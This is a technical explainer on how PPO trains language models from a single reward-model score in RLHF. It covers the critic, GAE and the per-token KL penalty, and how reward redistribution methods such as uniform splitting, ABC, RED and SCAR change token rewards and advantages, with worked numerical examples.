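# How redistributed token rewards interact with the PPO critic, GAE and the per-token KL penalty

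## How PPO trains a language model from a single score

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to write responses that people prefer. Labellers compare responses to the same prompt, a second network learns from their choices to score any response, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that its responses score higher. Early work mostly used proximal policy optimisation (PPO) for that last step. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced PPO and tested it on simulated robots and Atari games. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied it to GPT-2. With 5,000 human comparisons, the model learned to continue a text in a requested style, and people preferred its continuations to those of the original model 86% of the time.

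PPO needs a reward for each token (a word or piece of a word), but the score is for the whole response. The standard approach, called terminal reward, assigns the entire score to the last token. Reward redistribution instead splits the score into one share per token before PPO runs. The shares affect the language model only indirectly, so the effect of a split also depends on a network that forecasts future reward, a weighted sum of forecast errors, a penalty for drifting from the original model and a clipped update.

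### A response as a sequence of decisions

In reinforcement learning, a learner repeatedly observes a state, chooses an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state until the episode ends. The policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state.

Text generation fits this description closely. Let $x$ be the prompt and $y_1, \dots, y_T$ the tokens of the response. The state at step $t$ is the prefix $s_t = (x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$, and the action is the next token $y_t$. The policy $\pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)$ is the language model with weights $\theta$, which assigns a probability to every possible next token. Appending $y_t$ to the prefix gives the next state.

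Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026) set out this correspondence in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* and stress that the transition is deterministic. Adding a given token to a given prefix always produces the same next prefix, whereas a robot that sends the same command to its motors twice may end up in two different positions. In a language model, all the randomness comes from sampling tokens.

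*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) notes that many implementations use a coarser description, treating the whole response as a single action with a single reward. The literature calls this a bandit problem. Popular later algorithms such as GRPO take roughly this view, comparing several responses to one prompt and assigning the same advantage to every token of a response. PPO, which makes a forecast for each prefix, is the standard example of the token-level view. Asking which token should receive which part of the score makes sense only in that view.

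### The reward at each token

The score comes from the reward model. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) describes the usual construction: take a pretrained language model, remove the final layer that produces token probabilities, and put in its place a linear layer that outputs one number at the last token. For a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$ to the same prompt, training minimises

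$$-\log \sigma\big(R(x, y_w) - R(x, y_l)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into a probability. The loss is small when the preferred response scores well above the rejected one. It contains only the difference between two scores for one prompt, so adding the same constant to both leaves it unchanged. The comparisons therefore fix how responses to a prompt rank against each other, and by how much, but not where zero lies.

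Maximising this score alone would be risky, because the reward model is reliable only on text that resembles its training data. RLHF therefore keeps a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning, the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and charges the trained model for moving away from it. Ziegler and colleagues replaced the score by

$$R(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)},$$

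and *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which proposes a way of avoiding reinforcement learning altogether, describes the same expression as the standard target for PPO. The KL coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the charge. Averaged over responses that the trained model samples, the log-ratio equals the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another.

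The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its logarithm is a sum over tokens. The charge for the whole response therefore breaks up exactly into one charge per token. This gives the standard reward formula, here in the form that Shen and colleagues use:

$$r_t = -\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)} \;+\; \begin{cases} R(x,y) & \text{if } t = T,\\ 0 & \text{if } t < T.\end{cases}$$

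Each token's reward $r_t$ includes its KL penalty, and the last token's reward also includes the score. Summing the $r_t$ recovers the expression of Ziegler and colleagues. PPO receives each penalty at the token that incurs it, but receives the score only at the end.

An individual penalty is negative, and so acts as a small bonus, when the trained model gives a token less probability than the reference model does. The average penalty, however, cannot fall below zero. The token rewards depend on the model being trained, but Shen and colleagues explain that in practice the implementation computes them all once, when it samples the response, and holds them fixed during the updates that follow.

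### From rewards to advantages

PPO belongs to the family of policy gradient methods, which change the weights along the direction

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} A_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)\right].$$

The gradient term is the direction that makes token $y_t$ more probable after its prefix, and $A_t$ is the weight on it. A positive weight raises the token's probability and a negative one lowers it. Most of PPO is designed to choose these weights well.

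The crudest choice is the **return**, the sum of all rewards in the response, $\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t$, used as the weight for every token. But a token cannot affect rewards that came before it. A better weight is the **reward-to-go**, the sum of the rewards from a given token onward:

$$G_t = \sum_{k=t}^{T} \gamma^{\,k-t} r_k .$$

The discount **gamma** ($\gamma$), between 0 and 1, gives less weight to rewards further in the future. RLHF usually uses $\gamma = 1$, as Ziegler and colleagues did, which reduces the formula to a plain sum. Lambert explains that the score applies to the whole response, so there is no principled reason to count it less at an early token than at a late one.

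Dropping the earlier rewards doesn't change the expected gradient. For a fixed prefix, the probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to 1, so the gradient of their sum is zero, which makes the average of $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)$ over sampled tokens zero too. That average stays zero when multiplied by anything fixed before the model picks $y_t$, such as past rewards or a forecast that depends only on the prefix. PPO can therefore subtract such a forecast to reduce noise without changing the expected gradient.

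The forecast comes from the **critic** $V$, a second network, usually of about the same size as the language model, that predicts the reward-to-go from a prefix:

$$V(s_t) \approx \mathbb{E}\left[G_t \mid s_t\right].$$

The critic and the reward model both take text as input and output a number. The reward model scores finished responses and stays fixed, while the critic takes an unfinished response and predicts the average reward, net of KL penalties, that the current language model will receive from that point on. This average changes as the language model changes, so the critic has to be trained alongside it.

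The **advantage** of a token is the expected reward-to-go once that token is in place, minus the expected reward-to-go before the choice:

$$A(s_t, y_t) = \mathbb{E}\left[G_t \mid s_t, y_t\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[G_t \mid s_t\right].$$

It measures how much better the token is than the model's average choice at that point. Neither expectation is available exactly, so PPO has to estimate the difference, and the simplest estimate is the **TD error** (TD stands for temporal difference):

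$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t).$$

The TD error at a token is the token's reward plus the change in the critic's forecast when the token is added to the prefix. No reward remains after the last token, so the forecast there is zero. If the critic were exact, the TD error in text generation would equal the advantage, because the current prefix and the chosen token determine the next prefix. Real critics are not exact, and their errors carry over into the TD error.

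**Generalised advantage estimation (GAE)**, from Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, also counts later TD errors. One can estimate an advantage by adding up the actual rewards for $k$ steps and using the critic's forecast for the rest. GAE averages these estimates over all $k$, with weights that fall by a factor $\lambda$ at each step, and the average collapses to

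$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_{l=0}^{T-t} (\gamma\lambda)^l \, \delta_{t+l}.$$

The GAE advantage estimate $\hat{A}_t$ is a weighted sum of the present and later TD errors. Code usually computes it from the last token backwards, using $\hat{A}_t = \delta_t + \gamma\lambda \hat{A}_{t+1}$. **Lambda** ($\lambda$), which is between 0 and 1, controls how much the estimate relies on the critic. At $\lambda = 0$, the estimate is the TD error alone, $\hat{A}_t = \delta_t$. At $\lambda = 1$, the intermediate forecasts cancel and the estimate is the observed reward-to-go minus the critic's forecast, $\hat{A}_t = G_t - V(s_t)$. Lambert gives 0.95 as a common default for language models.

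### One iteration of PPO

At the start of each iteration, the current model, called $\pi_{\text{old}}$, generates responses to a batch of prompts (512 for the summarisation tasks of Ziegler and colleagues), and the program stores the probability of each token. The reward model then scores each finished response, the reference model computes its own probabilities for the same tokens, and the critic produces a forecast for every prefix. The program uses the standard formula to compute the token rewards from the scores and the two sets of probabilities.

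PPO then computes the advantages and the critic's targets. In an invented example, a four-token response has score $R = 1$ and log-ratios of 0.2, 0, −0.1 and 0.5 between the trained model and the reference model. The settings are $\beta = 0.1$, $\gamma = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.95$, and the third column gives the critic's forecasts.

| Token | Reward $r_t$ | Critic $V(s_t)$ | TD error $\delta_t$ | Advantage $\hat{A}_t$ | Critic target |
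|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.02 | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.39 | 0.89 |
| 2 | 0.00 | 0.60 | −0.20 | 0.32 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.55 | 0.95 |
| 4 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.95 |

The second token has a negative TD error because it lowered the critic's forecast from 0.60 to 0.40. Its advantage is still positive because the rest of the response did better than the critic had forecast, and GAE carries most of that difference back to earlier tokens. The four TD errors add up to 0.44, which is the return of 0.94 minus the initial forecast of 0.50. The target in the last column is the advantage plus the old forecast, $\hat{A}_t + V_{\text{old}}(s_t)$, which would equal the reward-to-go at $\lambda = 1$.

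The policy update follows. Sampling is expensive, so PPO often takes several gradient steps on one batch (Ziegler and colleagues made four passes over each). After the first step, the model in training is no longer the model that wrote the responses. PPO tracks the gap with the ratio

$$\rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid s_t)},$$

which starts at 1, and it maximises the average over tokens of

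$$\min\Big(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\; \operatorname{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, \hat{A}_t\Big).$$

The clip function limits the ratio to between $1 - \epsilon$ and $1 + \epsilon$, typically with $\epsilon = 0.2$. Suppose a token had probability 0.10 at sampling. If its advantage is positive, the update stops raising its probability once it passes 0.12, and if its advantage is negative, the update stops lowering it once it falls below 0.08. The objective takes the minimum of the clipped and unclipped terms, so the limit applies only in the direction the advantage favors. If a token with a positive advantage has become less likely, perhaps as a side effect of updates to other tokens, the unclipped term applies and the gradient still raises its probability.

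In the original PPO experiments, Schulman and colleagues tested seven simulated robotics tasks and scaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. The average score was 0.82 with clipping at 0.2 and −0.39 with no limit on the policy update. This is strong evidence for limiting the update in some way when each batch is used for many updates. It applies less directly to language models because, as Lambert points out, practitioners often take only one gradient step per batch, in which case the ratio stays at 1 and clipping has no effect.

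The clip limits the size of each update, while the KL penalty discourages the model from moving far from where it started. Patel (2025) explains in *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* that the ratio in the clip uses the latest sampling model, which changes every iteration, and the ratio in the penalty uses the original model throughout.

Last, the critic takes its own gradient steps to reduce the squared difference between its forecasts and the targets. In the example, these steps would raise all four forecasts, the third one most. The program then discards the batch, and the updated model generates a new one.

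### One number after hundreds of tokens

Schulman and colleagues open their GAE paper with the credit assignment problem, the delay between actions and their effect on rewards. In the style experiments on GPT-2, the delay was short because each continuation was only 24 tokens long. Ordinary chat responses run to hundreds of tokens, and Lambert puts the answers of reasoning models at ten thousand to more than a hundred thousand. Under the terminal reward, the first 399 tokens of a 400-token response receive only KL penalties. The last token also receives the reward model's score, which doesn't show which sentences raised or lowered it.

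Apart from the KL penalties and the weighting by position that $\lambda$ introduces, only the critic's forecasts at each prefix make one token's advantage differ from another's in the same response. Those forecasts start out poor and improve only as the critic trains on targets dominated by each response's single score. Shen and colleagues warn that such sparse rewards can make the targets noisy or badly calibrated, and that the resulting errors in the advantages can destabilise PPO.

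## From one score to a reward for every token

Reward redistribution changes one input to PPO, the list of token rewards. It adds a share of the score to each token's reward, and the critic, the KL penalty and the clipped update can stay as they are.

An invented example helps compare the splits. A response has four tokens and a score of $R = 2$. The reward model also scores unfinished responses. It gives 0 for the prompt alone, then 0.5, −0.5, 1.5 and 2 after each successive token. The second token therefore lowered the score by 1, and the third raised it by 2.

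### Four ways to split the score

The **uniform** split divides the score by the number of tokens, so each token in the example receives 0.5. It contains no information about which tokens mattered. Researchers mostly use it as a baseline, to separate the effect of giving rewards earlier from the effect of giving them to the right tokens.

Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024) proposed **attention-based credit (ABC)** in *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Each position in a transformer gathers information from other positions through a weighted average, using attention weights that add up to 1. The reward model produces its score $R$ at the final position. ABC takes the final position's last-layer attention weights, averages them over the layer's parallel attention heads to get a weight $\alpha_t$ for each token, and gives token $t$ the reward $\alpha_t R$. With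 $R = 2$ and weights of 0.1, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.1, the token rewards are 0.2, 0.4, 1.2 and 0.2.

The reward model computes these weights anyway, so ABC adds almost no computation. But attention weights are never negative, so every share has the same sign as the score. The second token in the example receives +0.4 even though the prefix score fell when the model wrote it. Chan and colleagues list this as a limitation and suggest that other attribution methods could detect negative contributions, though they would require much more computation.

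**RED**, short for reward redistribution, uses the prefix scores directly. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *RED*, apply the reward model's output layer at every position instead of only the last, and pay each token the change in score:

$$c_t = R(x, y_{\le t}) - R(x, y_{\le t-1}).$$

Here $c_t$ is the share of token $t$ and $y_{\le t}$ is the response up to and including that token. One pass through the reward model yields all the shares. A share can be negative, as in the example, where the shares are 0.5, −1, 2 and 0.5.

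RED relies on the reward model giving meaningful scores to unfinished text, although its training compares only finished responses. To check the resulting shares, Li and colleagues asked 20 annotators to review them in 10 responses each, and the annotators called 97% of the sequences reasonable. However, the annotators were told to consider only the most important words and had no alternative split for comparison. The study therefore supports the broad pattern of the shares more than the value of any single one.

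Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SCAR*, borrow the **Shapley value** from cooperative game theory, where it divides a joint payoff among players. Imagine the players joining one at a time in a random order. A player's Shapley value is the average amount by which the payoff rises when that player joins. In SCAR the players are $N$ pieces of the response, which can be tokens, phrases or sentences, and the payoff $v(S)$ of a subset $S$ is the reward model's score for a text that keeps those pieces and fills the other positions with blanks. The value of piece $i$ is

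$$\sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(N-|S|-1)!}{N!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

SCAR pays this amount at the last token of the piece and nothing at the piece's other tokens.

Suppose the first two tokens of the example form one piece and the last two another. Alone, the first piece scores −0.5 and the second scores 1 (an invented number). Together they score 2. The first piece adds −0.5 if it joins first and 1 if it joins second, an average of 0.25. The second piece adds 1 if it joins first and 2.5 if it joins second, an average of 1.75. RED would assign the same two pieces −0.5 and 2.5, because it uses only the order in which the model wrote them.

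The averaging requires scoring $2^N$ subsets, more than a billion for 30 pieces. Cao and colleagues therefore use Owen values, an approximation that arranges the pieces in groups and, when valuing a piece, adds or removes the other groups whole. This reduces the number of evaluations to the order of $N^2$. In their example, a film review, the word "moving" receives +4.0 and several early tokens receive negative shares, while ABC gives much of the credit to the final full stop.

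| Split | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal reward | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Uniform | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| ABC | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 2 |
| RED | 0.5 | −1 | 2 | 0.5 | 2 |
| SCAR, two pieces | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 1.75 | 2 |

### Prefix-based and whole-response splits

For PPO, the most important difference between these methods is whether a token's share depends on the tokens that come after it. In a **prefix-based split**, the share depends only on the text up to and including that token, while in a **whole-response split** it also depends on later tokens.

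RED is prefix-based. It uses the reward model's score for each prefix as a **potential**, written $\Phi$, and gives each token the change in $\Phi$. Uniform, ABC and SCAR split the reward using the whole response. A uniform share depends on the final score and length, ABC's attention weights come from a pass over the finished text, and SCAR's Shapley values average over combinations that include later pieces.

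If only the last token of the example changes and the score drops from 2 to −1, RED's first three shares stay at 0.5, −1 and 2, and the last becomes −2.5. The uniform shares all become −0.25. Even if the attention weights stayed the same, ABC's shares would become −0.1, −0.2, −0.6 and −0.1, so the third token's share would go from the largest positive one to the most negative because of a later token.

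Li and colleagues call RED's rewards non-Markovian, meaning that they depend on more than the current state and action. That description doesn't fit text generation, where the state is the entire prefix, so the state and the chosen token determine both of the scores whose difference is the reward.

Chan and colleagues present ABC as a form of potential-based shaping. Their potential is the final score multiplied by the sum of the attention weights so far, and both depend on the finished response. With greedy decoding, where the model always picks its most probable token, the prefix determines the ending, so the potential is well defined. PPO samples its tokens, so one prefix can lead to many endings, each with its own value for the potential. They mention averaging over endings, but ABC as they run it gives each token its share of the score from the one sampled response. This leaves a gap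 in the proof, but it doesn't show that ABC favors the wrong responses, since the shares still add up to the score.

### Where the split sits in PPO

After sampling, an iteration with a split runs in this order:

1. Score the response with the reward model and keep whatever the split needs (the attention weights for ABC, every prefix score for RED).
2. Normalise the scores, if the trainer does so. RED needs the same scaling on every prefix score.
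3. Split the score into one share $c_t$ per token.
4. Mix the shares with the terminal reward.
5. Subtract the KL penalty at each token.
6. Run GAE on the resulting rewards.
7. Compute the policy and critic losses and take the gradient steps.

Steps 3 to 5 amount to a single formula for the token reward:

$$r_t = m\,c_t + (1-m)\,R\,\mathbf{1}[t=T] - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)}.$$

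The indicator $\mathbf{1}[t=T]$ is 1 at the last token and 0 elsewhere. The **mixing weight** $m$ is the fraction of the score that the trainer distributes through the split, so $m = 0$ gives the terminal reward and $m = 1$ gives the pure split. The ABC, RED and SCAR papers write it as $\beta$, $\beta_c$ and $\alpha$. With the RED shares, $m = 1$, a KL coefficient of $\beta = 0.1$ and log-ratios of 0.2, 0, −0.1 and 0.5, the token rewards are 0.48, −1.00, 2.01 and 0.45. They add up to 1.94, which is the score minus the total KL penalty of 0.06, and the terminal reward gives the same total.

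Li and colleagues' pseudocode follows the same order but has no normalisation step. It collects the reward model's output at every position and subtracts each output from the next to get the shares. It then builds a second list that is zero except at the end-of-text token, where it holds the score. Finally, it takes a weighted sum of the two lists and subtracts $\beta$ times the difference in log-probabilities. Any reinforcement learning algorithm that accepts token rewards can use the resulting rewards.

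Standard libraries need little modification. In an older version of TRL, a popular library for training language models by reinforcement learning, the reward function documented in Hugging Face's *Trainer* takes one score per response and returns a list of token rewards that include the KL penalties. Chan and colleagues changed the PPO trainer to accept a list of rewards instead of a single score. Their trainer inherits the rest from TRL, and they warn in the notes to their code that new versions of the library may break it. TRL's later PPO trainer scores responses itself, using a reward model whose location is passed in the example command in Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, so the code that splits the score across tokens now has to go inside the trainer. The GAE function in verl, another training library, already takes token-level rewards and needs no change.

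A method can also apply the split after computing the advantage. *S2T-RLHF* (2026) divides the score among sentences and then among tokens, but it uses the resulting proportions to reweight a single advantage for the whole response, the score minus a baseline, without building token-level returns. Every token's advantage therefore has the same sign as the overall advantage, and the split changes only its size. In ABC, RED and SCAR, the shares pass through GAE and the critic, so they can change the sign of a token's advantage.

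### Bookkeeping

The sum of the token rewards should equal the original score or differ from it only by a constant that depends on the prompt alone. Several small mistakes break this rule, and training can continue without an error message.

RED's shares don't quite add up to the score. In the sum, every intermediate prefix score appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, which leaves

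$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} c_t = R(x,y) - R(x,\varnothing),$$

where $R(x,\varnothing)$ is the score of the prompt alone. If that score were 0.8 in the example instead of 0, the first share would be −0.3 and the total 1.2. With a mixing weight of $m$, the total is short by $m$ times the prompt-only score. The shortfall is the same for every response to a given prompt, so it can't change which response is best.

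Li and colleagues nevertheless argue that the offset helps training by encouraging exploration on some prompts and caution on others. They tested a version of RED that spreads the offset evenly over the tokens, which restores the original total. On a question-answering dataset, this version's average test score was 2.77, compared with 3.48 for ordinary RED and 1.46 for PPO with the terminal reward. Both versions of RED rank the responses to a prompt identically, so the gap in their scores must come from how training proceeded or from chance, and the reported scores have no error bars.

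SCAR instead defines the value of an empty response as 0, whatever the reward model would output for the prompt alone, so its shares add up to the full score. With exact Shapley values, the share of each of the $N$ pieces includes $1/N$ of the prompt-only score, because each piece joins first in $1/N$ of the possible orders.

An indexing mistake when implementing RED does more harm than the offset. RED takes differences over the prompt and response together, so the first response token's share is its prefix score minus the score at the prompt's last position. If the code cuts out the response before taking differences, the first token has no earlier score to subtract, and the code may leave its share at zero. The shares in the example then become 0, −1, 2 and 0.5, which total 1.5. The missing 0.5 is the prefix score after the first token, which varies from response to response. Training would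 then maximize the final score minus that prefix score, which would favor first tokens with low scores.

ABC has a similar problem. Its attention weights add up to 1 over everything the reward model reads, including the prompt and special markers. *Lost in the Context* (Dou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measured where one reward model's attention went. In the last group of layers it plots, 33% fell on the marker that opens the text, 27% on an end-of-text marker and only 20% on the response.

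Raw attention weights of 0.02, 0.04, 0.12 and 0.02 sum to 0.2, so they would distribute only 0.4 of the example's score of 2. Chan and colleagues normalise the weights by dividing each by their sum, which here gives the 0.1, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.1 used above. Without this step, a response that scores 1.5 and receives 30% of the attention would get a total reward of 0.45, more than the response that scores 2.

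The first formula in the ABC paper also adds the shares on top of the terminal reward, so the score counts twice. The mixed form, which Chan and colleagues recommend in practice, keeps the total constant.

Redistributing the reward also requires matching the reward model's tokens to the policy's. Under the terminal reward, the reward model can use any tokeniser (the program that cuts text into tokens), because it passes on only one number. ABC requires the policy and the reward model to share a tokeniser, which Chan and colleagues point out rules out many publicly available reward models. If the tokenisers differ, the policy might write "un" and "believable" while the reward model splits the same word into "unbeliev" and "able". A simple mapping assigns each share to the policy token in which the reward model's token ends. Both of the reward model's tokens end within "believable", so it receives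 both shares. This preserves the total but loses some detail, because the two shares are merged.

If the policy samples the end-of-text token, that token is an action and needs a share of the reward and a KL penalty like any other. If the program appends the token afterwards, the trainer must move any share that falls on it to the last token the policy sampled. Responses that hit the length limit have no end-of-text token, and TRL can deduct a fixed penalty from their scores. RED's differences don't include that deduction, so the trainer must subtract it separately at the last token.

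Responses in a batch are padded with filler tokens to the same length. For this reason, the function documented in PyTorch's *torchtune.rlhf.get rewards ppo* accepts the index of each response's last valid token. In verl, the GAE loop skips positions outside the response, so any share of the score placed on padding is lost. A uniform split that divides by the padded length would therefore give short responses too little reward. If the four-token example is padded to eight tokens, each real token receives 0.25 and half of the score is lost. A response of eight real tokens with the same score would keep all of it, so the model would learn to write longer answers.

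## Returns and advantages when gamma and lambda are one

At $\gamma = 1$ and $\lambda = 1$, a token's advantage estimate is the undiscounted sum of the remaining rewards minus the critic's prediction. The effect of a split therefore follows from the definitions of the token rewards, the TD error and GAE. The KL penalties for a given response are the same under every split and cancel when splits are compared, so this section sets $\beta = 0$. It also sets the mixing weight to $m = 1$, so that the whole score goes through the split.

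### The same return, different rewards-to-go

The return is the sum of every reward in a response, so it doesn't depend on where a split puts them. In the running example, all five arrangements have a return of 2. RED's offset, the prompt-only score, is 0 in this example.

*RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) bases a method for games with delayed rewards on this equality. It calls two decision problems strictly return-equivalent if they differ only in their rewards and every episode has the same expected return in both. Its first theorem is that moving rewards around within each episode leaves the optimal policies unchanged. Each episode's total reward stays the same, so every policy's average return does too.

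*Calculus on MDPs* (2022) shows that at $\gamma = 1$, adding the change in a potential $\Phi$ to each reward changes the return by $\Phi$ at the end minus $\Phi$ at the start. The start is the prompt, which the policy doesn't choose.

PPO, however, weights each token by its reward-to-go, and this does depend on the split:

| Split | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal reward | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
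| Uniform | 2 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| ABC | 2 | 1.8 | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| RED | 2 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| SCAR, two pieces | 2 | 2 | 1.75 | 1.75 |

When the shares add up to the score, each entry is the score minus the shares already paid:

$$G_t = R - \sum_{k<t} c_k .$$

If PPO weighted every token by the full return, all five rows would be 2, 2, 2, 2 and the split would have no effect. The rows differ only because PPO leaves out the rewards that come before each token, on the assumption that the token cannot affect them. This assumption is true for RED but not for the uniform, attention and Shapley splits, where a token can change the shares of the tokens before it.

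### A prefix-based split is a change of critic

Let $\Phi(s_t)$ be the potential of the prefix before token $t$ (for RED, the prefix score). At every token except the last, the split pays $\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$. With a critic $V$, the TD error is

$$\delta_t^{\text{split}} = \Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t) + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t) = U(s_{t+1}) - U(s_t), \qquad U = V + \Phi .$$

Under the terminal reward, these tokens receive zero reward, so their TD error is the change in the critic's value estimate. If the critic output $U$ instead of $V$, the TD error would be the same number, $U(s_{t+1}) - U(s_t)$.

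The last token needs a separate check, because the forecast after the end of the response is zero by definition. The split pays $R - \Phi(s_T)$ there, which gives

$$\delta_T^{\text{split}} = R - \Phi(s_T) + 0 - V(s_T).$$

With terminal reward $R$ and critic $U$, the last TD error is $R + 0 - U(s_T)$, which is again the same. This match requires the critic's value after the end to be zero in both cases. Replacing $V$ with $V + \Phi$ there as well would set that value to $R$, and the last TD error would count the score twice.

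The TD errors therefore agree at every token. GAE is a weighted sum of TD errors, so the advantages agree too, whatever the weights:

$$\hat{A}_t^{\text{split}}[V] = \hat{A}_t^{\text{terminal}}[V + \Phi] \qquad \text{for every } \lambda .$$

A numerical check uses a deliberately bad critic that outputs 0.5 for every prefix. The prefix scores before the four tokens are 0, 0.5, −0.5 and 1.5, so $U$ is 0.5, 1, 0 and 2.

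| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RED reward | 0.5 | −1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| TD error, RED with $V$ | 0.5 | −1 | 2 | 0 |
| Terminal reward | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| TD error, terminal reward with $U$ | 0.5 | −1 | 2 | 0 |
| Advantage at $\lambda = 1$, both | 1.5 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Advantage at $\lambda = 0.5$, both | 0.5 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The derivation holds for any $\Phi$ that assigns a number to each prefix, even if that number is not a sensible judgement of the unfinished text, provided the last share brings the total to the score. Conversely, an ordinary PPO run could produce any set of advantages that RED produces if its critic made the right predictions. For the policy update, a prefix-based split only adds a fixed function to the critic.

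Two older results come close to this identity. In the GAE paper, Schulman and colleagues show that a TD error is a reward shaped with the potential $V$, and that GAE sums these shaped rewards with weights that are multiplied by $\gamma\lambda$ at each step. RED shapes the rewards with $\Phi$ before GAE shapes them with $V$. Potentials add, so the combined potential is $V + \Phi$.

The other result, from *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2011), concerns Q-learning, in which the learner keeps a table of Q-values, its estimates of the expected return for each action in each state. Wiewiora compares a learner that receives shaping rewards with one that instead starts with $\Phi(s)$ added to every entry for state $s$. Given the same experience, the two make the same changes to their tables throughout training. If they choose actions by the differences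 between Q-values, as most learners do, they also behave identically.

Wiewiora's equivalence holds throughout learning, while the identity for PPO holds for one batch with a given critic. Any $\Phi$ can be added to a value table entry by entry, which is why the textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) states the equivalence for the tabular case. PPO's critic is a neural network, and $V$ may be easier or harder for it to learn than $V + \Phi$.

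### No gain with an exact critic

Suppose the final score, averaged over the model's possible continuations, is 0.8, 1.0, 0.4 and 1.6 before each of the four tokens in turn. An exact critic for the terminal reward outputs these values. With RED, an exact critic predicts only the rewards still to come, so it outputs each value minus the score of the prefix before that token.

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
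|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal reward: reward-to-go | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Terminal reward: exact critic | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| RED: reward-to-go | 2 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| RED: exact critic | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Advantage, both | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 0.4 |

The advantages match for this response, and the same subtraction makes them match for every other response the model might sample, so their variance is also identical. An exact critic already accounts for any information about the outcome in the prefix scores, so replacing the row of 2s with RED's rewards-to-go doesn't make the advantages more informative. At $\lambda = 0$ the estimates differ from those in the table, but both arrangements still give 0.2, −0.6, 1.2 and 0.4.

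Li and colleagues prove the general version in an appendix. Assuming exact value functions, they show that shaping lowers each one by $\Phi$ and leaves the advantage unchanged. This supports their conclusion that shaping keeps the direction of the policy gradient, but not their conclusion that it allows faster convergence, because identical advantages produce identical updates. If RED learns faster than PPO with the terminal reward, the difference must come from errors in the critic.

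### The potential as a baseline

Early in training the critic's errors are large. In the extreme case, it outputs the same constant for every prefix. The weight on token $t$ is then $R$ minus that constant with the terminal reward, and $R - \Phi(s_t)$ minus the same constant with RED.

$\Phi(s_t)$ depends only on the prefix, which is fixed before the model picks token $t$, so subtracting it leaves the expected gradient unchanged, just as subtracting a critic's forecast does. Schulman and colleagues note that GAE at $\lambda = 1$ gives an unbiased gradient estimate, meaning one whose average equals the true gradient, however inaccurate the critic is. By the identity, the same holds when $V + \Phi$ takes the critic's place. A reward model that scores unfinished text inaccurately can therefore make the updates noisier at this setting, but it can't bias them.

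Whether the noise rises or falls depends on how well the prefix score tracks the final score. Across responses, at a given position,

$$\operatorname{Var}(R - \Phi) = \operatorname{Var}(R) + \operatorname{Var}(\Phi) - 2\operatorname{Cov}(R, \Phi).$$

This is smaller than $\operatorname{Var}(R)$ when

$$\operatorname{Cov}(R, \Phi) > \tfrac{1}{2}\operatorname{Var}(\Phi), \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad \operatorname{corr}(R, \Phi) > \frac{\sigma_\Phi}{2\sigma_R},$$

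where $\sigma_\Phi$ and $\sigma_R$ are the standard deviations of the prefix score and the final score (and $\Phi$ varies at all). In terms of a regression line, a prefix score that is one point higher must go with a final score that is more than half a point higher on average.

If both scores have variance 1, subtracting $\Phi$ reduces the variance to 0.4 when their correlation is 0.8, leaves it at 1 when the correlation is 0.5, and raises it to 1.6 when the correlation is 0.2. If the standard deviation of the prefix scores is half that of the final scores, any correlation above 0.25 is enough to reduce the variance. The worst case would be a reward model whose output fluctuates widely over the first few words, because it would combine a large $\sigma_\Phi$ with a low correlation.

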